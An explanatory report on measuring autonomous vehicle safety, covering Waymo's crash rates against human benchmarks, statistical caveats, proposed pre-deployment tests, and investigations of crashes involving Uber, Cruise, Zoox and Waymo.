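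The raw counts are particularly misleading for driver assistance. NHTSA's web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that most of these cars belong to private owners. A manufacturer whose cars don't transmit crash data may never learn that the system was on. Engadget's *Trump's team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*, published during the 2024–25 presidential transition, cites Reuters' finding that Tesla had reported over 1,500 crashes and accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal ones. But the law professor Bryant Walker Smith told Reuters that Tesla has more such cars on the road than other companies and collects more data from them. Without mileage data and equally complete reporting, the 40 fatal crashes don't show whether Tesla's system is more dangerous than its rivals'.

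### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. To compare its cars with human drivers, Waymo takes its crash counts from its own reports to NHTSA, and the human crash rates from police records and state traffic estimates. Outsiders can check the crashes against NHTSA's files, but they have to rely on Waymo for the mileage. The method comes from peer-reviewed papers, the latest covering 56.7 million miles, and the newer figures are Waymo's own update.

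| Outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 per cent fewer (85 to 99) |
| Airbag inflated in the Waymo car | 13 | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95 per cent fewer (92 to 98) |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 per cent fewer (77 to 85) |
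| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 per cent fewer (79 to 85) |

The counts follow from the rates and percentages that Waymo publishes, and the intervals follow from the counts. The third row shows how the calculation works:

1. At the human rate of 1.61 per million miles, 271.3 million miles would bring about 437 crashes in which an airbag inflates. Waymo reports 357 fewer, which leaves 80.
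2. Dividing 80 by 271.3 gives a rate of 0.29 per million miles.
3. Chance alone makes such a count vary. If crashes are independent, the count follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events. The 95 per cent interval contains every long-run average that is reasonably compatible with seeing 80 crashes, from 63.4 to 99.6.
4. Dividing these limits by 437 gives 0.145 and 0.228. Waymo's cars therefore had between 77 and 85 per cent fewer of these crashes than human drivers, with a best estimate of 82 per cent.

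This treats the human rate as exactly known, which makes little difference here. Waymo illustrates this with an earlier count of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, compared with a human rate based on 17.8 billion miles. The best estimate was 71 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers, with an interval of about 59 to 80 per cent. Once the human drivers had covered more than 100 million miles, adding more human miles barely changed the interval, because almost all of the random error comes from Waymo's smaller mileage.

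The figure for serious injuries is based on only three crashes, but human drivers would have had about 58, so even the cautious end of the interval is a large reduction. The count could still rise, because Waymo relies on police reports to decide whether an injury was serious and marks a case as unknown if it hasn't obtained the report by publication. One more serious-injury crash would change the reduction from 95 to 93 per cent.

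### Which human drivers?

The choice of human rate matters much more than the random error. Here are the figures for crashes with any reported injury, city by city:

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71 per cent fewer |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90 per cent fewer |
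| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65 per cent fewer |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84 per cent fewer |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87 per cent fewer |

Waymo's crash rate varies by a factor of 1.7 between cities and the human rate by a factor of 3.4, so most of the difference between the 65 and 90 per cent reductions comes from variation in the human rate. Comparing the whole Waymo fleet with Phoenix drivers would give a reduction of about 65 per cent, and comparing it with San Francisco drivers would give 90 per cent.

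Crash rates also vary between streets within a city, so Waymo weights the human rate by where its own cars drive. This avoids comparing a robotaxi that spends its day downtown with people driving in quiet suburbs. Because of this weighting, the benchmark changes as the service spreads. In the previous edition of the data, which ran to March 2026, Waymo gave a human injury rate of 7.25 for San Francisco, and three months later it was 6.71. The rate probably fell because Waymo's new miles were on streets with fewer crashes, rather than because people drove more safely.

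The human rates also leave out freeways, because Waymo has driven few miles on them. Suppose people did 40 per cent of their driving on freeways and crashed half as often there per mile. Including those miles would lower the human rate by a fifth, and an 82 per cent reduction would shrink to about 77 per cent. It would be unfair to compare cars that mostly use city streets with a human rate that includes freeways, but people do this without noticing when they take the human rate from national statistics.

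Police records understate the human crash rate, since NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to police. Waymo corrects for this by raising the human injury rate from about 2.56 to 3.77, which makes its own rate 82 per cent lower than the human rate instead of 74 per cent. If half of all injury crashes went unreported, it would be 87 per cent lower. Waymo acknowledges that the unreported share may differ between cities and that its intervals don't include this uncertainty. It makes no correction for airbag crashes or serious injuries, so those comparisons probably understate the difference slightly.

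A less obvious mistake is to compare a robotaxi's crash rate with human crashes per mile, rather than with crashed human-driven vehicles per mile. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that hits somebody else's car after 100 miles has the same record as either driver, but would look twice as dangerous when compared with one crash in 200 miles. Police-reported crashes in the United States involve 1.8 vehicles on average. If that also holds for injury crashes, using the wrong unit would change Waymo's 82 per cent reduction to 68 per cent.

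None of these changes comes close to reversing the result. The strongest remaining objection is that the human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers in old cars. Waymo replies that the average is the right standard for measuring the effect on today's traffic, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Waymo also can't adjust for the time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night.

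Insurance claims partly show how the age of human-driven cars affects the comparison. A study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re and co-written by Waymo researchers found that Waymo's cars had 76 per cent fewer property damage claims than human drivers over 3.8 million miles, and no bodily injury claims. A later study of 25 million miles found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims. Compared only with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent. Waymo describes the later study as still under peer review. Claims are useful because they don't depend on whether anyone called the police, but Waymo took part in this research too.

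### Comparing crashes in similar circumstances

Waymo's advantage varies widely by type of crash. At intersections, it had 15 injury crashes, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers over the same distance. It had 7 with pedestrians against an expected 93, and 9 with cyclists against 65. But it had 88 front-to-rear crashes against an expected 169, only 48 per cent fewer. It had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag inflated, where 13 were expected, a difference that could be due to chance. One plausible explanation is that a Waymo car can avoid running a red light but can do little about a driver who hits it from behind. Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault, on the grounds that fault is a legal question.

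Most companies publish no comparable mileage, so researchers have looked for ways to learn from crashes alone. One is the matched case-control study, which medical researchers also use to study rare diseases. Researchers match crashes of one kind (the cases) with crashes of another kind that happened in similar circumstances (the controls), then see which features are more common among the cases. *A Matched Case-Control Analysis of Autonomous vs Human-Driven Vehicle Accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) applied this design to 2,100 crashes of vehicles with driving systems or driver assistance and 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles.

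One analysis concludes that in most comparable situations, vehicles with driving systems were less likely to crash than human-driven ones. The exceptions were crashes at dawn or dusk, which were 5.25 times as likely for driving systems, and crashes while turning, which were 1.98 times as likely.

These factors are easy to misread because a comparison among crashes doesn't account for miles driven. For example, front-to-rear crashes make up 48 per cent of Waymo's injury crashes but only about 17 per cent of those expected from human drivers, so the odds that a given injury crash is front-to-rear are 4.7 times as high for Waymo. Yet Waymo has about half as many front-to-rear injury crashes per mile as expected from human drivers. Their share is higher because Waymo has reduced other injury crashes even more.

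The same could be true at dusk. Suppose a fleet has 18 per cent of the human crash rate outside dawn and dusk, and spreads its driving over the day as people do. A factor of 5.25 would then put it at about 95 per cent of the human rate at dawn and dusk. Losing nearly all of its advantage would be worth investigating, but the fleet wouldn't be more dangerous than a human driver. If it also did more of its driving at dusk than people do, part of the 5.25 would reflect that extra driving.

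The result for turning seems to conflict with Waymo's 96 per cent reduction in injury crashes at intersections, but both could be right. The case-control study pools many companies and dates from when Waymo had driven only a small part of its present mileage, and companies report light scrapes that most human drivers never report. The mileage-based figure is much better evidence about injuries in Waymo's current service, while the case-control result is more useful as a hint about where developers should look.

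### Deaths, software and causes

Waymo doesn't publish a separate death rate and says it hasn't driven far enough for one to be statistically significant. Its mileage is just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet with no deaths would need. But the "serious injury or death" category combines the two outcomes, so we can't tell from it whether any of the three crashes was fatal.

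Waymo cites simulations of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its system avoided all of them when it took the place of the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it took the place of the other driver. This is good evidence that the system avoids some common human mistakes, but the simulations can't reveal fatal mistakes that only a driving system would make, because every case began with a human mistake.

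The totals also combine every version of the software. Waymo argues that splitting them would leave too few crashes in each group, and that most of the miles are recent anyway because the fleet has grown so fast. Between the two latest editions, which cover driving through March and June 2026, the total grew by 50.7 million miles and about 27 injury crashes, or 0.53 per million miles, compared with 0.71 up to March. But 27 crashes are compatible with any rate from 0.35 to 0.77, and Waymo may have revised older cases between editions, so this isn't good evidence of an improvement.

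A bad update would show up in some rows of the record but not in others. At the earlier rate, a quarter of this size would have about 36 injury crashes, and a doubling to 72 would be unmistakable. The expected number of serious-injury crashes is about 0.6, and if an update doubled that rate, there would still be a one-in-three chance of seeing none in the quarter.

Causes are even harder for outside researchers to establish. A company can ask NHTSA to keep confidential the three parts of a crash report that these researchers would most want to read: the system's version, whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of what happened.

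Crash statistics leave out some failures. Stillman, in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*, reports that Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, and that its cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. If a car passes a stopped school bus without a crash, its miles still count as safe. Waymo also excludes crashes that its cars may have contributed to without touching anyone. This keeps the comparison with police data fair, because those data don't count such vehicles either, but it leaves out cases such as a robotaxi braking for no reason and causing the two cars behind it to collide.

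Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also question how far the results extend, because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo replies that it compares the cars with people driving in the same areas. This is a fair reply for those areas, but none of Waymo's five cities gets appreciable snow, so the record contains almost no evidence about driving in snow.

### Measuring behaviour before deployment

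Crash records exist only after the cars are on the road. In June 2026 NHTSA withdrew its proposal for a voluntary programme to evaluate driving systems (Mondaq, *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026), and it is now planning a rule. The rule's entry in the Office of Management and Budget's rulemaking agenda mentions repeatable tests of "behavioral competencies" and metrics to predict and track safety, but NHTSA hasn't decided what the tests will be.

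*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an independent tester run two tests on a finished driving system, without needing to see inside it.

The first, the Behavioral Competency Test, resembles a driving test and tests each skill in its own scenario, such as another car cutting in or a pedestrian crossing. The distance to the other car and the difference in speed when it starts to move over define each cut-in case. The tester works out how hard the system would have to brake to avoid a collision and sorts the cases into five levels of risk, leaving out trivial cases and those in which a collision is unavoidable.

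The system must avoid a collision in every case selected from the three middle levels to receive a certificate for that skill, with a stated level of confidence. Liu and colleagues also want to measure how close it came to a collision and whether it braked too late or too hard, since needlessly hard braking can cause a crash behind it. They cite research in which over 90 per cent of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, and argue that basic skills deserve as much attention as rare emergencies.

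The stated confidence depends on the assumption that a system that passes one case will probably pass similar ones. The range of cases counted as similar is narrower for harder cases. This assumption is reasonable for a controller whose braking changes smoothly with distance. It is less safe for a learned policy, which can fail in isolated cases, as Ruderman and colleagues' maze agents did.

The second test, the Driving Intelligence Test, estimates a crash rate. The system drives in simulated traffic modelled on recordings of real drivers. Because those recordings contain very few crashes, the simulated drivers are made to make mistakes, such as briefly overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles. The tester adjusts how often they make each kind of mistake until the mix of crash types resembles real crash statistics.

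The test uses importance sampling to produce enough crashes. At each moment it identifies the vehicle that poses the greatest threat. It calculates the threat by multiplying the chance that a driver makes a given manoeuvre by the chance that the manoeuvre causes a crash. A swerve that has a one in 10,000 chance of happening and causes a crash 50 per cent of the time therefore ranks above a manoeuvre that is ten times as likely but causes a crash only 1 per cent of the time. The test makes that one vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more frequent and does not alter the rest of the traffic.

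The test estimates the chance that a manoeuvre leads to a crash by using a model of a human driver in place of the system under test. If the system fails where a person would have coped, the test may miss much of the risk, as in the example with the two kinds of road. Simulating drivers who overlook nearby vehicles also won't produce a construction zone, a school bus or a fire engine parked across two lanes, so the tester has to add those deliberately.

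A predicted crash rate, unlike a certificate for a single skill, is easy to check once the cars are in service. If the test predicts 0.3 crashes with an airbag deployment per million miles, a fleet should have about 15 in its first 50 million miles. Thirty would be far too many to attribute to chance, and would mean that the simulated traffic was too easy or that the service had moved to harder streets.

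## Investigations of single failures

If a fleet crashes far more often than a test predicted, its operator knows that something is wrong but not what to repair. Because a driving system records what it detects, predicts and does, an investigation of one crash can establish the order in which the system made its decisions and which conditions had to coincide for the crash to happen. The investigation often also suggests a test that would have exposed the fault earlier.

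### A pedestrian with a bicycle in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates such accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the system's own data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

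| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
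| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system detected the pedestrian early and tracked her until the crash. But every time her classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it couldn't determine that she was moving sideways across the road. Instead, it used default predictions that an unknown object would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

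The speeds in the table show that the car could still have stopped comfortably more than three seconds after it first detected her. To stop in time, it needed a steady deceleration of about 1.8 metres per second squared at first detection, about 4.0 at 2.6 seconds before impact, and about 8.4 at 1.2 seconds, when the system recognised the emergency. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7, so by then the car could no longer stop before hitting her. The crash would count as unavoidable at that point under the test that Warner and colleagues applied to their simulated truck, which also used a limit of 7.

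Also by design, the system then suppressed braking for one second to avoid braking hard for false alarms. It used that second to check the hazard and give the operator time to act, but didn't alert her that it had begun. When the second was over, the system still couldn't avoid the crash within its braking limit, and its design didn't allow it to brake hard merely to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour, and most of the reduction from 44.8 came from slowing for a right turn on its planned route.

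The system relied on the operator to handle emergencies, but she looked down towards her phone six seconds before the crash and looked up again one second before it. She had looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the force of the impact.

Uber's system also disabled a third safeguard, the Volvo's automatic emergency braking, whenever it was driving the car. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for which system should take priority if both sent commands. The two robots in the corridor also lacked a shared rule for acting together.

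Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with its own braking system switched on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, and its specification for avoiding or mitigating pedestrian collisions went up to only 43 miles per hour, slightly below the car's speed when the simulated brakes came on. The standard system would probably have helped, but the simulations aren't precise enough to put the chance of missing her at 85 per cent.

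The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing causes, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight. The software had failed for more than four seconds, but the NTSB reasoned that everyone expects a system under development to fail, so safety depends on the safeguards around it. An engineer repairing the software would start with the discarded positions, and Uber changed the system to keep them.

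The failure indicator existed long before this crash, since any tester would count hitting a pedestrian as a failure. Uber still needed the right initial condition, a person walking a bicycle across an ordinary road at night. Little in its crash record pointed to this scenario. The fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and in 33 of its 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, another vehicle had hit Uber's.

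### A pedestrian dragged in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against her signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane, but oncoming traffic stopped her in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which also hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet.

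Cruise commissioned two reports on a robotaxi crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical causes. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with a California regulator. Koopman (2024), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, combined their timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Its speed (mph) | Event |
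|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane |
| −4.8 | – | Her predicted path and the Nissan's are consistent with a collision |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She has just landed in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The system sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | 18.6 | The Cruise car hits her |
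| +1.78 | 0 | The car stops |
| +1.83 | – | The car pulls forward, reaching 7.7 mph |
| +5.8 | – | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers a stop |
| +8.8 | 0 | The car comes to rest |

Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the Cruise car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian. Exponent calculates that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented any contact, but concludes that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the system had reacted to the Nissan's crash. These findings are hard to reconcile, because the Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. A system that braked in response to a collision in the next lane would have had 2.1 seconds to send the command.

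Exponent also concludes that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian. It assumes that drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, so only the fastest would have braked in time. This is a fair defence against the claim that the car was worse than a person, but Koopman points out that the industry promotes its cars as having better sensors and faster reactions than people. He also notes that the car kept accelerating while the pedestrian crossed its lane, because the system predicted that she would be gone before the car arrived. That prediction was correct, but California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

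The dragging is a clearer failure. The car's collision detector worked out the point of impact from the pedestrian's last tracked position. She was so close to the front of the car that its lidar (laser sensors) could see only her raised leg, so the detector registered a side impact. After a frontal impact with a pedestrian, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there, but the protocol for a side impact was to pull over in the outermost lane.

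The car was already in the outermost lane, but Cruise's map had mislabelled the lane's edge. The system didn't classify the car's position as a valid stopping place, so the car drove on with a person underneath it, although it was already where it was meant to stop. Agents in mazes can fail in a similar way when they don't recognise the goal.

Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The system classified the pedestrian only intermittently, but Exponent found that this didn't contribute to the dragging, because the collision protocol treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible person. The system's error was in locating her. An engineer who had only a count of pedestrian collisions might have spent months improving the classifier, which would not have kept the car from moving. Cruise used deep learning to predict the paths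 of other road users, but testing that model alone would have missed both the faulty impact location and the map error.

Cruise's human remote assistants connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but this was too late, because the car had paused for only a twentieth of a second and was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed a person's permission to move again, since it had just lost track of a pedestrian it had probably hit.

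In January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles per hour in Santa Monica braked but hit a child, who got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the car stopped almost immediately, and a remote assistant called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the side of the road. Koopman recommends this order, although this situation was simpler because the child had walked away.

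Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, issued a recall for a related weakness, the risk that its system loses track of a person close to the car (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037*, 2025). Zoox argues that a collision at higher speed wouldn't lead to the same danger, because a separate system detects impacts and notifies its remote staff. The Cruise case suggests that this notification protects the person only if the car waits for an answer.

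Cruise's car had a failure indicator for the first impact, which worked in real time but recorded the wrong location. The car had no comparable check for a person trapped underneath. A wheel-speed check ended the dragging after 20 feet; the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. A tester could place a dummy where the lidar can't see it and count any movement after the impact as a failure. In simulation, the tester could delete the pedestrian from the car's perception at the moment of impact, much as Nascimento and colleagues did with other vehicles.

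### A car edging out of a driveway in Las Vegas

Both pedestrian crashes involved several faults in succession, but a single wrong prediction caused an empty Zoox robotaxi to hit a passenger car in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. Nobody was injured, but the crash is instructive because Zoox could describe the conditions for failure narrowly enough to test them.

Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a vehicle that creeps out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stops. At speeds above 40 miles per hour, the system could be too confident that the vehicle would continue into the lane, and it planned the robotaxi's path around that prediction. For example, it might have steered for the space that the vehicle was predicted to leave. When the vehicle stayed where it was, the robotaxi had too little time to change its plan.

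This resembles a coordination failure, because each vehicle's safe choice depended on what the other was going to do. Stopping at the edge of the road is sensible, and steering behind a car that is pulling out can be too, but the two actions are dangerous together. The robotaxi followed its plan correctly, but it was too confident in its prediction to allow for the other driver doing something different.

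Zoox paused all its driverless cars after the crash. Two days later, it confirmed in simulation that the problem occurred only above 40 miles per hour, and it resumed service in areas with lower maximum speeds. It had identified the cause by 11 April and updated every car on public roads by 17 April. On 1 May, it filed a recall covering 270 vehicles and reported that all of them had the defect. Every car ran the affected software, so any of them could have failed in the same situation.

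Speed plausibly mattered, since braking distance grows with the square of speed. But Zoox doesn't report how many simulations it ran or how it varied the other vehicle's movement, and it gives no timeline of the crash. Without these details, an outside engineer can't check whether the failure disappears at 39 miles per hour or only becomes rarer. The report is good evidence of how Zoox understood the fault, but it does much less to show that no similar fault remains.

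Zoox already counted collisions as failures, which was a suitable indicator, but confident predictions that turned out to be wrong would have been a better one for this fault. Recordings show whether a vehicle edging out of a driveway then continued or stopped, so engineers could check how often the predictions were right, at each speed and level of confidence, without waiting for a crash. Wrong predictions should be much more common than collisions, because many do no harm when the other vehicle is far away or the robotaxi is slow.

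### A school bus and a wrong answer in Austin

A failure can also arise between a car and the people who assist it remotely. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent its remote assistants a prompt asking whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Michigan answered "No". The car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The NTSB counted six vehicles that passed the bus during this stop, including the Waymo and a car following it. No crash occurred.

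The car followed its procedure when it stopped, asked for help and acted on the answer. Asking was a sensible response to uncertainty, but the assistant, whose job was to supply information the car lacked, gave a wrong answer. Testing the driving software alone would not reveal this failure if the tester always gave correct answers. A better test would include wrong and delayed answers and check whether the car still moved when its own cameras showed an extended stop arm. It would also need to measure how often the car refused correct instructions, since a car that ignores its assistants could block the road.

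The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled its cars in December, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. The January case shows that repairing the software isn't enough if a human's wrong answer can override the car's correct decision to stop. It doesn't prove that the software update failed, because the car passed the bus after receiving a human's answer.

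State law had already defined this failure, but a failure indicator based on collisions would miss it. Passing the bus is dangerous because a child might step out from in front of it, which happens on only some passes. A tester would therefore learn far more from counting passes than from waiting for an injury.

### How failures come to be investigated

The two federal inquiries into Waymo's behaviour near schoolchildren began in different ways. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) lists a mandatory crash report as the reason for opening the inquiry. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* lists a media report about a car in Atlanta. At that point, the form recorded no public complaints, manufacturer reports or crashes. Without the media report, the school bus inquiry might have begun much later.

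Investigated failures are a poor sample of all failures, because those with injuries, video or a public dispute are more likely to attract attention. A car that takes a dangerous gap in traffic without crashing may leave no record outside its operator's files. The selection also affects how much detail is available. The NTSB published a full report on the Tempe death, while the Zoox recall fills three pages. The difference in length doesn't mean that deaths have more complicated causes than minor collisions.

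Access to evidence varies too. The NTSB relied on Uber to play back the driving system's data, but it could compare the car's movements with separate recordings from Volvo's equipment. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, its client, and says it can't guarantee that the data was accurate or complete. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School (Stanford CIS, 2024) notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that the published analysis is heavily redacted. Even so, Exponent published enough timings for Koopman to challenge its interpretation.

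### Reading a crash backwards

Knowing how a crash ended makes earlier signs look more obvious than they were. The predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car's impact. Those predictions alone do not show that the Cruise car should have braked, because predicted paths may cross many times a day without a collision when a driver slows down or a pedestrian steps back.

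Suppose this ends in a collision one time in a million. If the cars brake every time, they will make about a million unnecessary stops for each collision they anticipate, and some of those stops may cause other crashes. Uber had suppressed braking because it worried about such false alarms. A fair test of a proposed warning sign must therefore include ordinary drives without a collision.

This objection applies less to braking after the Nissan had hit the pedestrian. Cars seldom encounter a collision in the next lane, so slowing down in response would cause few unnecessary stops. Both signs can look equally clear in hindsight, but the collision would have been much more useful for deciding whether to brake before the outcome was known.

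Testing a repair only on the crash that prompted it doesn't show whether it would prevent others. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the Tempe pedestrian and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. But engineers making this change already know her path, speed and position, so testing it only on her crash is like testing a maze agent on the mazes it trained on. It would be more convincing to test the software on crossings the engineers hadn't used, with people walking at different angles, pushing other objects or changing direction halfway.

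### How often the same thing happens

An investigation usually starts from one failure and doesn't count the similar situations that ended safely. Dividing by Uber's 50,000 trips along the Tempe route wouldn't show how often its system fails when someone crosses away from a crosswalk, because most trips may have included no such person. One death would mean a failure rate of one in ten if only ten trips included one, but one in 10,000 if 10,000 trips did.

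Even when the mileage is known, a single event gives a very uncertain rate. Cruise described the San Francisco crash as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. If such injuries occur independently, one injury in five million miles gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about one in 200 million miles to one in 900,000. Knowing the exact cause of the crash would not narrow that range.

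In the earlier formula, the failure probability *p* is the sum of *d*(*x*)*f*(*x*) over all initial conditions. An investigation identifies one condition *x* in which the agent failed. Investigators can estimate *f*(*x*), the chance of failure in that condition, by simulating it repeatedly, but simulation can't show *d*(*x*), how often the condition occurs in ordinary use. For the school buses in Austin, estimating *d*(*x*) would require counting every stopped bus that Waymo's cars met, including those they waited for.
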